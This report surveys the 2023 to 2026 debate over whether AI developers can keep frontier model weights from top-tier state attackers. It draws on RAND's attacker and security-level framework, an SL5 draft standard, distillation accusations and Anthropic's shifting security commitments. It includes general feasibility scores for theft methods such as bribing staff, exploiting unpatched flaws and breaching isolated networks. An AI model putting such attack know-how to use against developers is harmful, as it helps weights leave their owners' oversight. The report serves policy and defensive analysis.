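# Can AI labs stop a top-tier state from stealing model weights? What insiders, officials and security experts have said, 2023 to 2026

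## What is being claimed: model weights, top-tier states and the security scale

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an answer. A trained model is mostly a file of these numbers, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, own the most capable models, known as frontier models. Since 2023, staff of those companies, government officials, security specialists and policy researchers have publicly debated whether the companies can stop the intelligence services of the most capable states from stealing the weights. Their answers differ widely, partly because they have different attackers in mind, and sometimes different kinds of theft.

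### Why a copy of the weights is enough

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US non-profit research organisation RAND, focuses on weights because they combine everything expensive about a frontier model: the computing power, the training data and researchers' improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs but still needs the architecture, meaning the layout of the network that the weights fit into, and may be able to infer it from the stolen file. The thief also needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At half a cent, $78 million would pay for about 15.6 trillion tokens of output, or nearly 12 trillion words. These figures are from 2024,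 but the imbalance comes from the way the models work, since training is a single large expense and each answer afterwards costs very little.

Theft also ends the developer's control over what people do with the model. Developers monitor the requests that reach their servers and train the model to refuse some of them. Sella Nevo, lead author of the RAND study, explained in an interview that neither measure works once the weights are stolen (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). A thief runs the copy on other machines, where the developer can't see the requests. Anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on examples of the behaviour they want.

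Nevo partly accepted the objection that stolen weights become outdated quickly because a better model will follow within months. He agreed that a stolen model's age matters if the concern is which country has the strongest models, though he thought a theft might still give the attacker years of advantage. But the developer having a better model by then hardly helps if the concern is that someone will use a dangerous one to do something terrible.

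Two years later, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) added another reason for concern. This draft standard, from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from the AI companies, mainly addresses companies that are close to automating their own AI research. Such a company gets more value from using a model in-house than from selling access to it, and a state that copied the model could use it for the same work.

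### Weights, outputs and methods

Distillation imitates a model without taking its weights. A company collects a very large number of answers from a rival's model and trains its own model on them. The resulting model has different weights but reproduces some of the original's abilities. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused China-based companies of doing this to American frontier models, as Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the agencies accused six companies of targeting Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Martindale (2026) wrote in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China had warned of countermeasures if the United States tried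 to constrain Chinese models.

Evidence of distillation does not show that anyone can steal weights. Distillation requires access to a model's answers, either as a customer or, as Martindale notes, by buying other people's conversations with it, while stealing weights requires getting a closely held file out of the developer's machines. The defences against the two have little in common. Not all sources separate them, however. RAND's study covers "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights and includes distillation in its catalogue of attacks, whereas Thiergart and colleagues list a model's outputs as a separate asset from the models and the research behind them.

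That research is easier to steal than the weights. RAND points out that an architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize and that many employees have to know it. Frontier weights run to terabytes, and most work with them does not require anyone to read the whole file. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee whom prosecutors had charged with taking thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters report of November 2026. The same report says that an outsider broke into OpenAI in 2023 and took details about GPT-4; OpenAI said that the hacker had reached only message channels open to the whole company. Whoever steals methods must still pay for a training run, but can use the methods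 again for the next model.

Company statements do not always distinguish model weights from other proprietary information. OpenAI did when Reuters asked about its main code repository, which many employees can read, and the company said that the repository does not contain the weights. Anthropic used broader language in its share-sale filing of October 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warned that nation-states or insiders could reach proprietary data, including information about its models. That phrase could cover a research memo as well as the weights.

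In 2024, Nevo could name two losses of model weights, Meta's Llama in 2023 and Miqu, from the French company Mistral, in 2024. Both were leaked by people who already had the files, and neither company had guarded its file closely. No state is publicly known to have taken a frontier model's weights, but this is weak evidence that none has, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

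### The attacker and the scale

A claim about stopping "a state" is too vague to test unless it specifies the attacker's capabilities. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by what they can bring to a single operation. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should withstand attackers in the class with the same number. The table combines RAND's definitions of the levels with attackers' head counts and budgets. The OC5 figures are RAND's, as restated by Thiergart and colleagues, and the others are those Nevo gave to Rodriguez and Harris.

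| Attacker | Resources for one operation | Matching level of defence |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: can likely thwart most untargeted or moderate-effort professional attacks |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Dozens of people, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | SL3: can likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
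| OC4: standard operations of leading cyber powers | Hundreds of people, up to $10 million | SL4: can likely thwart most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | About 1,000 specialists, years of work, up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most such operations |

The gap between the last two rows matters most to the dispute. Nevo said OC4 is the highest level most countries can reach, but the strongest states can run a hundred such operations a year. These states reserve OC5 for the handful of targets they want most. An OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 one, specialists whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, and infrastructure and access that the state has built up over decades. From OC4 upwards, operations can also include human spies and physical break-ins.

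RAND also defines the top level more weakly than the others. SL1 to SL4 "can likely" stop their attackers, while SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim to stop most operations, so a developer that reached it would still have no guarantee. For most of its analysis, RAND assumes a foreign state that wants to copy the weights in secret. A developer would have a harder task if its own government were prepared to use its powers against it at home.

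A statement that a company is protected against "state actors" can therefore refer to anything from the middle of the table to the bottom. Anthropic's policy, for example, required safeguards called ASL-3 for models above a certain level of capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the full list of attackers that these safeguards were meant to work against. Most of the list corresponds to OC3 (criminal groups, corporate spies and the company's own employees), but it also includes "state-sponsored programs that use broad-based and non-targeted techniques". Anthropic wrote in the same policy that it expected to need a higher standard later to protect against theft by "state-level adversaries". Someone could therefore quote the policy selectively to claim either that ASL-3 covered states or that it did not.

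A security level describes a particular system. Developers use weights in training, research, internal work and the service they sell, and sometimes a customer runs a copy on its own premises. RAND warns that one poorly protected copy undoes the protection of all the others, so "the weights are at SL3" is meaningful only if every system that holds them is at SL3.

### Four questions that speakers run together

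Even when people agree that they are discussing the theft of weights by an OC5 attacker, they shift between four questions. Would developers' current defences stop the attacker? Could any developer build defences that would, and by when? How much would such defences slow development? If nobody can rule out theft, can a developer at least make it slower, more expensive or easier to detect?

Whether today's defences would hold is a factual question, and the answer can change. RAND judged that, as of mid-2024, achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It also said that developers would probably need help from the national security community to get there, which suggests it thought SL5 could be achieved later, though people often repeat the finding as if it were permanent.

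Whether anyone could build such defences depends on how much time they have and who helps. The task force behind the SL5 draft wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. It starts with the parts that take years, such as secure buildings and security features inside AI chips. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private employer can vet its staff well enough without government involvement, and whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand a state at all. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), written by a larger group that included people from RAND and the security company Irregular, drew on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. It concluded that AI developers face threats from states that no company can deal with alone. The experts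 ranked a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets as most important. It is therefore consistent to believe that no company could manage SL5 by itself but that one with government support could.

Being unable to secure model weights is different from being unwilling to slow down to do it, although people use "can't" for both. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". His reason was the intensity of competition, so the obstacle he described is commercial, and better engineering would remove it only if it reduced the delay that security causes. That delay could be large. Under the SL5 draft, the machines that handle protected weights sit in isolated enclaves, each inside a single building, and any transfer above a set limit must go on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues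 concede that these requirements might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. A company could have the knowledge and money to build all this and still decline, for fear that a less careful rival would overtake it.

Nevo warned against fatalism. He said that although perfect security does not exist, security can be improved, and each improvement raises the resources an attacker needs and so reduces the number of organisations that could succeed. The size of the weights helps the defender because large files take longer to copy. A one-terabyte file takes about 17 minutes to copy at a gigabyte per second, but nearly four months if egress controls, which limit how much data can leave the machines, hold the flow to 100 kilobytes per second. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme to lengthen covert copying from minutes and hours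 to days and years. Its stated goal is to move a developer from SL3 to SL4 and lay a basis for SL5, which is more modest than stopping every top-priority operation. Delay is most useful if someone notices the leak before the copy is complete, or if the model has lost much of its value by then. Nevo's point about ageing implies that for a model that is dangerous in anyone's hands, delay helps mainly if the leak is noticed in time.

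Remarks like "labs cannot stop China" and "this problem is solvable" are common in this debate, and both can be true. The first may mean that current defences would fail if China made a developer's weights one of its few top priorities this year. The second may mean that a developer could reach SL5 by the end of the decade if it had government help and accepted a large loss of speed. Someone who makes the second claim may well agree with the first. The two contradict each other only if the first means that no developer could ever build a defence that holds against an OC5 operation, and the second means that one could.

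If the defences are merely inadequate today, the remedy is to build better ones, starting early on whatever takes longest. If no defence could ever hold, spending on SL5 might still delay theft and keep out weaker attackers, but a government worried about its strongest rival would have to rely on deterrence or on developers not training the most dangerous models.

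## The RAND study of 2024 and the experts it consulted

People who say that no company can yet protect its weights from the strongest states usually cite *Securing AI Model Weights* by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024). The researchers drew their main conclusions from interviews with experts and did not test any company's defences or investigate a theft. The study's reliability therefore depends on whom they interviewed and how they combined the answers.

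### How RAND made the study

RAND published an interim version of the study in 2023, by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and three colleagues, including Jason Matheny, then RAND's president. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reported that the team had identified about 40 ways to attack a developer and obtain its weights. The final version, published in May 2024 after more than a year of work, listed 38.

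The RAND team interviewed 32 experts by its own count, although the study's conclusion gives the number as 31. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security, and four more were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies. The rest were six government specialists in information security, six prominent figures from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. More than half worked or had worked for AI developers, while fewer than one in five came from government. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the national security experts came from several countries and that the team had spoken to people who work on attack as well as defence.

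The team also read several hundred documents, including academic papers, government guidance, commercial security reports and press coverage, mainly to support and illustrate what the interviewees said. It listed an attack method if it found public evidence that someone had used the method successfully against a real system, or if most of the experts who commented thought the method new but likely. It listed a few methods because several experts testified to real cases that remain secret, so readers have only the experts' word for those. The real cases had many kinds of target, such as companies and government agencies, and few involved AI.

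Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Michael Vermeer of RAND reviewed the draft. Gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the work. Five of the six authors worked at RAND. The sixth, Lahav, came from the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, whose web page *Securing AI Model Weights* describes him as its chief executive. He had a commercial interest in developers taking the threat seriously, which is a reason to check the study's reasoning but not evidence that it is wrong.

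### Who the named experts were

In June 2024 RAND added acknowledgements to the study, thanking 18 experts by name and others who had not opted to be named. RAND did not list their employers, but at least ten of the 18 held well-known posts or had recently left them.

Four of the experts worked for technology companies. Jason Clinton led security at Anthropic, Vijay Bolina at Google DeepMind and Phil Venables at Google Cloud, while Chris Rohlf worked on security at Meta. Three came from the US government. Anne Neuberger was deputy national security adviser for cyber at the White House, Lisa Einstein advised the cyber defence agency CISA on AI, and Chris Inglis had been deputy director of the NSA and then the first US National Cyber Director. Another three had moved from AI companies into government. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, had just joined the US AI Safety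 Institute. Geoffrey Irving had left Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung had left OpenAI, for its British counterpart. The other eight were Mark Greaves, Eric Lang, Tara Michels-Clark, Nikhil Mulani, Ned Nguyen, Nicole Nichols, Wim van der Schoot and Heather Williams.

Several of these people, or their employers, have also spoken publicly about whether companies can protect their weights. Their agreement with RAND is not fully independent confirmation, because RAND had consulted them. A company that cites the study may be citing advice that its own head of security helped to shape. The advantage of the overlap is that RAND had access both to company staff, who know their own defences but seldom know what a foreign intelligence service can do, and to officials who know the attackers but seldom know how a developer trains and serves a model.

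RAND cautioned that not all the experts supported every recommendation and conclusion, and that their views were not necessarily those of their employers, including the US government. The study describes a range of opinion but does not report how many experts held each view or which sectors those experts came from. Readers cannot tell, for instance, whether government specialists were more pessimistic than company staff. Knowing this would help in judging both groups' later statements.

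### What each class of attacker could do

RAND scored all 38 methods for each of the five attacker classes. It asked the experts for estimates, showed them draft scores and invited corrections, and then held workshops with them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Because some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, the scores are what RAND calls a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a true average. RAND also rejected any claim that contradicted known cases.

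A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, and a score of 5 means more than an 80 percent chance. The table shows the scores for three of the methods as percentages.

| Method, in general terms | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using known flaws in software that the target has not updated | 40–60% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Bribing an employee or otherwise winning their cooperation | up to 20% | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
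| Getting into a network that has no outside connection | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

OC5 attackers get the top score on 20 of the 38 methods, OC4 attackers on nine and OC3 attackers on two. The number of methods that are realistic only for states is about a dozen in the study's summary and eight in its main text, while applying the main text's rule to the published scores gives nine. These differences are small, but they show that the numbers are rough.

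Each of these percentages describes one operation trying one method against an average technology company with SL1 defences, the lowest level, plus whatever specific defence the method is meant to overcome. An attempt counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if much remains to be done, so none of these figures is the chance that someone steals the weights. The percentages also allow for the attacker's willingness to accept the cost and risk, so a low one may reflect reluctance as well as difficulty.

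Combining the scores would not produce a probability of theft either. If a theft requires three steps and each has a 70 percent chance of success, it succeeds about a third of the time. But if a state makes five independent attempts with a 30 percent chance each, at least one succeeds about 83 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a failed one may alert the defender or teach the attacker something. Calculating an overall figure would require knowing how many steps a theft takes, how often the state tries and what the company has done to stop it, none of which the study estimates.

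Nevo and colleagues thought their scores might be too low for states. States probably have methods that no outside expert knows about, and they pay less than the market price for an attack. A software flaw might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but a state that already has one can use it again for very little.

The scores are also dated. RAND marked the AI-specific methods as liable to change quickly, and it gave distillation no more than a 20 to 40 percent chance for any attacker below OC5. If the accusations US agencies made in September 2026 are right, distillation had become routine for commercial firms about two years after the study.

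### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 ask of a company

For each security level, the authors drew up a benchmark, a list of measures they estimated to be the minimum for a system at that level. They meant the lists as a starting point for security teams, not as a certification standard. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

At SL3, a company assumes the attacker is already inside or knows about a flaw the company has missed. It keeps the weights on dedicated machines under central control. Staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The company runs a programme to detect insider threats and pays an elite outside team, with access to its designs and code, to attack it. Any attacker has to get through two independent layers of security.

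Because a state can be expected to defeat ordinary software protections, SL4 requires hardware to enforce the important limits, including how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The company must also have four independent layers of security and use confidential computing, which protects data even while a processor is working on it. It must periodically test employees' integrity, vet its investors, and have security staff with experience of dealing with intelligence agencies. RAND expected SL4 to require much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than SL3.

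SL5 requires eight independent layers of security. The weights sit on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers, and nobody handles them unsupervised. Protection must match the US government's requirements for top secret intelligence. The company either makes its own software and hardware or buys them from an extremely reliable source, and it also protects its executives. If an important service breaks down, engineers may not plug in an outside device to fix it, even if customers have to wait.

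Each doubling of the layers, from two to four to eight, greatly reduces the share of attacks that get through if the layers fail for unrelated reasons. For example, if each layer stops half of the attacks that reach it, two layers let through one attack in four, four layers let through one in 16, and eight layers let through one in 256. Nevo explained in the interview that several layers work well against an attacker who knows of one or two undisclosed software flaws, but a state that knows of 50 or 100 may have one for every layer. The failures are then no longer unrelated, and adding layers helps much less than the arithmetic suggests.

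The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3, but they disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation. They disagreed most about the measures that would do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture.

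The experts disagreed especially sharply about limits on outgoing data. Some called them extremely useful and thought they would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The experts overwhelmingly agreed on the value of sound basic security infrastructure, and of confidential computing as the next step, although confidential computing was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

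The experts also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, and others said that such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. Nevo defended small numbers with a calculation. If a company has 50 employees with full access and is 98 percent confident in each of them, the chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, so the chance of a leak is nearly two-thirds. With ten employees, it falls to about 18 percent. The 98 percent is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that each employee decides independently. Still, it shows that a company can trust each employee and face a large risk of a leak, which is why RAND also wanted interfaces that stop anyone from copying the whole file.

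### What Nevo said in his own voice

Nevo gave the interview in August 2024, three months after the study came out. He was then director of RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats and emerging technologies, and he said his biosecurity work might bias him towards worrying about biological misuse of AI. He was also defending a study he had led.

He acknowledged that the evidence about the most capable attackers is thin. The security industry sees tens of thousands of attacks by amateurs and individual professionals every year, so it knows what they can do. It sees fewer attacks by organised groups, and there is "huge uncertainty" about the most capable states.

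He rejected both extremes of expert opinion. He thought known breaches had clearly disproved some interviewees' claim that standard industry practice protects a company even from the most capable states. Others had told him that nothing physically possible would stop those states, which he thought "slightly overstates" the case, because states are known to have wanted some secrets and failed to get them.

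His answer to the optimists is the easier one to check, but it doesn't rebut the most optimistic experts in the study. They relied on SL3, which demands much more than standard industry practice, and a breach at a company with ordinary defences doesn't show that SL3 would have failed. In answering the pessimists, he did not name any of the secrets that states had failed to get, so the listener has to trust him.

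The cases he did describe mostly show how capable states are. He attributed the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. The intruders hid an entry point in updates for a widely used network management product. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the intruders exploited the entry point in more than 200 of them, including the Pentagon and Microsoft. They went unnoticed for about 14 months. But Nevo pointed out that getting into the Pentagon's network did not give them all of its documents. The case is strong evidence that states can enter well-funded networks, but weaker evidence that they can get a particular file that its owner has isolated.

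He also described a technique for breaking ciphers that academics discovered in the late 1980s. IBM later disclosed that it had known of the technique since the mid-1970s, and that the NSA had known of it even earlier and had persuaded the company to keep it secret. For well over a decade, designers outside IBM and the NSA could not deliberately protect their ciphers against it. A defender today cannot know whether a state has a similar secret technique that would work against its systems, and this is probably the best argument that nobody can be sure of stopping a top-tier state.

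Nevo said that the software and hardware AI companies use for machine learning were "shockingly insecure", worse than other software infrastructure. He blamed the pace of the industry and the rush to market. He said that chip makers usually had not had the low-level code on their AI processors audited, and that some widely used training tools carried a warning that they were not meant for secure environments. Money and time can fix these faults, so they are stronger evidence that defences were weak in 2024 than that good defences are impossible.

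### What RAND added in 2026

On 20 July 2026, RAND published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which applied the 2024 method to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better, rather than to model weights. Nevo and one other co-author from the first study took part. Vermeer again reviewed the work, this time alongside Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official responsible for cyber policy.

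The new study keeps the old framework's five attacker classes and renames its defence levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5, to distinguish them from a parallel set for insights, ISL1 to ISL5. It identifies 44 ways of stealing insights. According to the study, improved methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival who stole several years' worth of these improvements could train a comparable model for a small fraction of the original cost.

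The authors found insights harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and someone can give one away in a short conversation. The experts they consulted rated threats involving people as highly feasible for attackers of every class, even amateurs, but in the 2024 scores, bribing an employee was out of reach for the two lowest classes. An amateur can learn an insight without bribery if a researcher accidentally reveals it in a conference talk.

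The 2026 study's main proposed defence is to divide up knowledge so that few people know a whole method. At ISL4 and ISL5 this would change how a company works. Staff might need vetting to government standards and face limits on travel and communication, and some work would move into isolated facilities. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that protection at these two levels "might require support from the national security community". In 2024 RAND had thought such help likely to be needed only at SL5. Government help may therefore be needed one level lower for insights than for weights, although the 2026 study words this need more cautiously than RAND did.

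Under the 2026 study's framework, a developer may choose a high security level for its weights and a lower one for its insights, such as WSL4 with ISL2. A state that fails to steal that company's weights might still steal its methods and train its own model, if it has the computing power. That would reduce what the company gains by protecting its weights. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods that produced them.

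### From "currently not possible" to "cannot be prevented"

Anthropic and others have cited the 2024 study's statement that SL5 is "currently not possible". The study includes several qualifications that many people leave out when they conclude from this statement that companies cannot prevent theft.

The most obvious qualification is the word "currently". In the summary, Nevo and colleagues estimated that the critical measures against the most capable attackers might take, for example, five years to develop and deploy, and they recommended starting soon. Five years from publication would be 2029, close to the target date of the task force behind the SL5 draft standard. The five years were not a forecast, however, because they would begin only when the work did, and Nevo and colleagues doubted that companies would do it unless someone pressed them to.

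The difficulty of protecting a model also depends on whether it is connected to the internet. The summary says that it is not feasible to protect models "that are interacting with the internet" from the most capable attackers, and the chapter on SL5 adds that this applies to defence with "off-the-shelf solutions and standard industry principles". A company that sells access to its model has to connect it to the internet somehow, so it has a harder problem than one that keeps a new model on an isolated network for its own researchers. But the study gives no reason to think that the second company could have reached SL5 in 2024, because the sentence about SL5 makes no exception for isolated models and several of the measures did not yet exist. The authors wrote that they had left out measures that required novel research or whose feasibility was unknown, so the obstacle was largely that the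 remaining measures still had to be developed. They did not claim to have found a physical or mathematical limit.

The conclusion also applies a finding about OC5 operations to theft in general. RAND did not call SL3 or SL4 impossible. It thought most of its urgent recommendations, such as reducing the number of people with access and keeping all copies on a few monitored systems, were feasible within about a year, but said frontier companies had not yet fully carried them out. These measures would help against criminals, insiders and the ordinary operations of many states, so the fact that SL5 is out of reach does not excuse a company for neglecting them.

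An OC5 operation could still fail against a company that has not reached SL5. Such a company has no good basis for claiming that it would stop most of these operations, but the attackers might make a mistake or decide that the risk of exposure was too great. The study does not estimate how likely this is. It also leaves government action out of its scope, so it says little about what a company and a government could achieve together, beyond predicting that the company would probably need help from the national security community.

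Even with its qualifications, RAND's finding means that in mid-2024 no developer that served its model over the internet could credibly promise to keep the weights from a top-tier state that had made stealing them one of its few top priorities. Buying better commercial security products would not have changed that. Some of the experts RAND consulted believed that no defence would ever work, but they were at one end of a wide range of opinion, and RAND did not adopt their view.

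## What Anthropic and its staff have said, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, quoted RAND's finding about SL5 in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause if it could not secure its models well enough. By then, its staff had been talking publicly about weight theft for almost three years. Over that time, the company's promises changed much more than its staff's estimates of how hard the problem is.

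### Early statements, 2023

In a July 2023 blog post, *Frontier Model Security*, Anthropic argued that developers should secure frontier models to levels "far exceeding standard practices for other commercial technologies". Its main recommendation was two-party control, under which no employee has standing access to the systems that train or run a model. An engineer who needs access asks a colleague, gives a business reason and gets it for a limited time. Anthropic, which was still introducing this method itself, said that large technology companies already used it against the most advanced attackers and that small AI companies could manage it too.

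Anthropic also proposed that officials treat frontier AI much like critical infrastructure, such as financial services, so that developers and agencies would share information about well-resourced attackers. It suggested that government contracts could require good security before any law did.

Anthropic did not claim in the post that a company could stop a top-tier state. RAND later placed approval by more than one person at SL3, two levels below SL5, and Anthropic wrote that it would have to go beyond these measures as models improved. It was more confident that research could continue. It acknowledged that security "can sometimes interfere with productivity" but thought that creative methods could limit the effect.

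Late in 2023 Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat that he probably spent "almost half" of his time thinking about how to protect "that one file", which held Claude's weights and took up about a terabyte. Anthropic had roughly 300 employees, and Clinton had joined nine months earlier after 11 years at Google. He said the file got more of the company's security resources than anything else. The company, he said, was less worried about losing valuable property than about a powerful technology spreading to people who would misuse it. He had in mind possible thieves ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states.

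Clinton's remark shows how much the company cared about its weights, but he did not say whether he could keep them from a state. He did describe some difficulties. Anthropic could not hire AI security experts because, in his view, none existed yet, so it looked for good security engineers who could learn quickly. New chips and clusters arrived so often that information went out of date within a month. He expected that attackers would soon find software flaws much more easily, and that within a year or two everyone would have to install security updates daily. He also had to protect the weights without slowing the researchers down. Few people knew more about Anthropic's defences than Clinton, but he had good reason not to tell a reporter about their weaknesses.

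Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, did not yet work at the company when he discussed the subject in 2023. He had co-founded Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and was helping METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. He was already connected to Anthropic through his wife, a co-founder of the company and its president.

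In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, excerpted in its *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), Karnofsky called it "very, very hard" to make an AI system difficult for a state to steal. But he argued that a defence can help even if it doesn't prevent the theft. A state would have to spend more money, take more risks and wait months longer to steal a well-protected model, he said, and by then the developer might have a better one.

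Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that the greatest security effort ever made might only raise the price of a theft to a billion dollars, which would be "peanuts" to China. Karnofsky replied that even if China could afford the theft, such a difficult operation would give the attackers many chances to make a mistake, and several failed attempts could use up the months that matter. He added that stealing a model is different from stealing it without getting caught, since governments could punish a theft they detected. He doubted that a state could steal a model within a week, unnoticed, no matter what the developer did to protect it. RAND's later figures support Karnofsky on cost, since a billion dollars is the most it expects any attacker to spend on one operation.

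When Wiblin suggested moving the whole training process into the NSA's building, Karnofsky answered that if the NSA can be secure, a company probably can be too, though it would take a lot of effort to work out what the agency does and adapt it. He favoured minimum security requirements for anyone training frontier models, and he saw a case for making companies treat every model as top secret. He added that he was not a security expert.

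### The first policy and Nick Joseph's defence of it

Anthropic wrote its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. If a model reached a certain level of capability, the company committed to pause training or delay release until it had a matching set of safeguards. The version in force in May 2024 required enough security that non-state attackers are unlikely to steal the weights and states "cannot steal them without significant expense".

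With that wording, Anthropic promised to make theft expensive for a state but not to prevent it, a position close to Karnofsky's argument about delay and risk. A leading cyber power can afford many OC4 operations a year, though many people would call the $10 million budget of each one a significant expense. Anthropic left the later levels, from ASL-4 upwards, largely undefined.

Some staff presented the commitment to pause as firm. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a critic in 2023 that the policy's text made the conditions for a pause very clear, and that the security conditions alone could trigger one.

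Nick Joseph, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of training, defended the company's Responsible Scaling Policy at greater length in an interview with 80,000 Hours in May 2024. He said that he worked under the policy but had not designed it, and that colleagues knew its details better. He said that ASL-3 security should withstand non-state attackers but "probably not state actors". The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that at ASL-4 not even countries should be able to steal the weights. Joseph agreed, but described the aim more loosely as protection against "more sophisticated groups". He said that 8 percent of Anthropic's staff worked on security, which covered employees' computers and other intellectual property as well as the weights, and that no one has perfect security.

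Wiblin doubted that Anthropic could keep to the policy. He imagined a time when Anthropic had models that it needed to protect from the best state hackers, its security had improved but not enough, and less careful rivals were moving ahead. After months or years of waiting, the company would have to take the risk or become irrelevant. In the exchange, which 80,000 Hours reprinted in 2025, Joseph accepted that this could happen. He said that Anthropic would not demand zero risk, and that stronger security would reduce productivity. At the extreme, only one person might have access to a model, and if even this was not enough, the company might not be able to train the model at all. The policy had tied Anthropic's commercial success to its safeguards, and he regarded that as one more way a company could fail.

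Joseph, who was more optimistic than Wiblin, expected that once models became really dangerous, Anthropic would be able to show the danger clearly enough to make a convincing case for a pause, because no company or government would want to be responsible for a disaster. The policy also let Anthropic continue if a competitor without such a policy was outpacing it. Joseph called this a last resort and denied that Anthropic intended it as a loophole.

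Joseph's defence therefore depended on two predictions: that Anthropic could prove the danger, and that governments and rivals would act on the proof. If either was wrong, the company would face the choice Wiblin had described. Joseph was well placed to know how Anthropic's leaders thought about the policy, but as head of training he had no special knowledge of foreign intelligence services and did not claim any.

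### What ASL-3 left out

By the time Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, its security standard excluded states that specifically target the company. The 2024 wording had at least required theft to be expensive for any state. Anthropic had therefore narrowed its promise about states before it rewrote the policy in 2026.

The standard also did not cover threats from sophisticated insiders, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still be vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service that had recruited one of its engineers.

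Anthropic staff understood the exclusion in different ways. Karnofsky, who joined the company full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, described the confusion a year later. Some colleagues believed the aim was to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which he thought unrealistic in the time available. Others believed such insiders were outside the goal. He judged that Anthropic probably met this lower standard even without the egress controls, which had become a main focus of its security work. If he was right, those controls still did not achieve the broader goal.

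Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where AI safety researchers debate and calls his own security background amateur, argued that even ASL-3 included requirements that could not be met. Anthropic disagreed. In May 2025 it had published a report describing its safeguards and explaining why it believed they met the standard, and in 2026 it wrote that ASL-3 "did prove feasible" at a reasonable cost to the company. The dispute is partly about what the ASL-3 text required, and outsiders cannot settle the rest without access to Anthropic's systems.

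### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Joseph's two predictions had failed, without naming him. The company had found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were already available by the time such studies finished.

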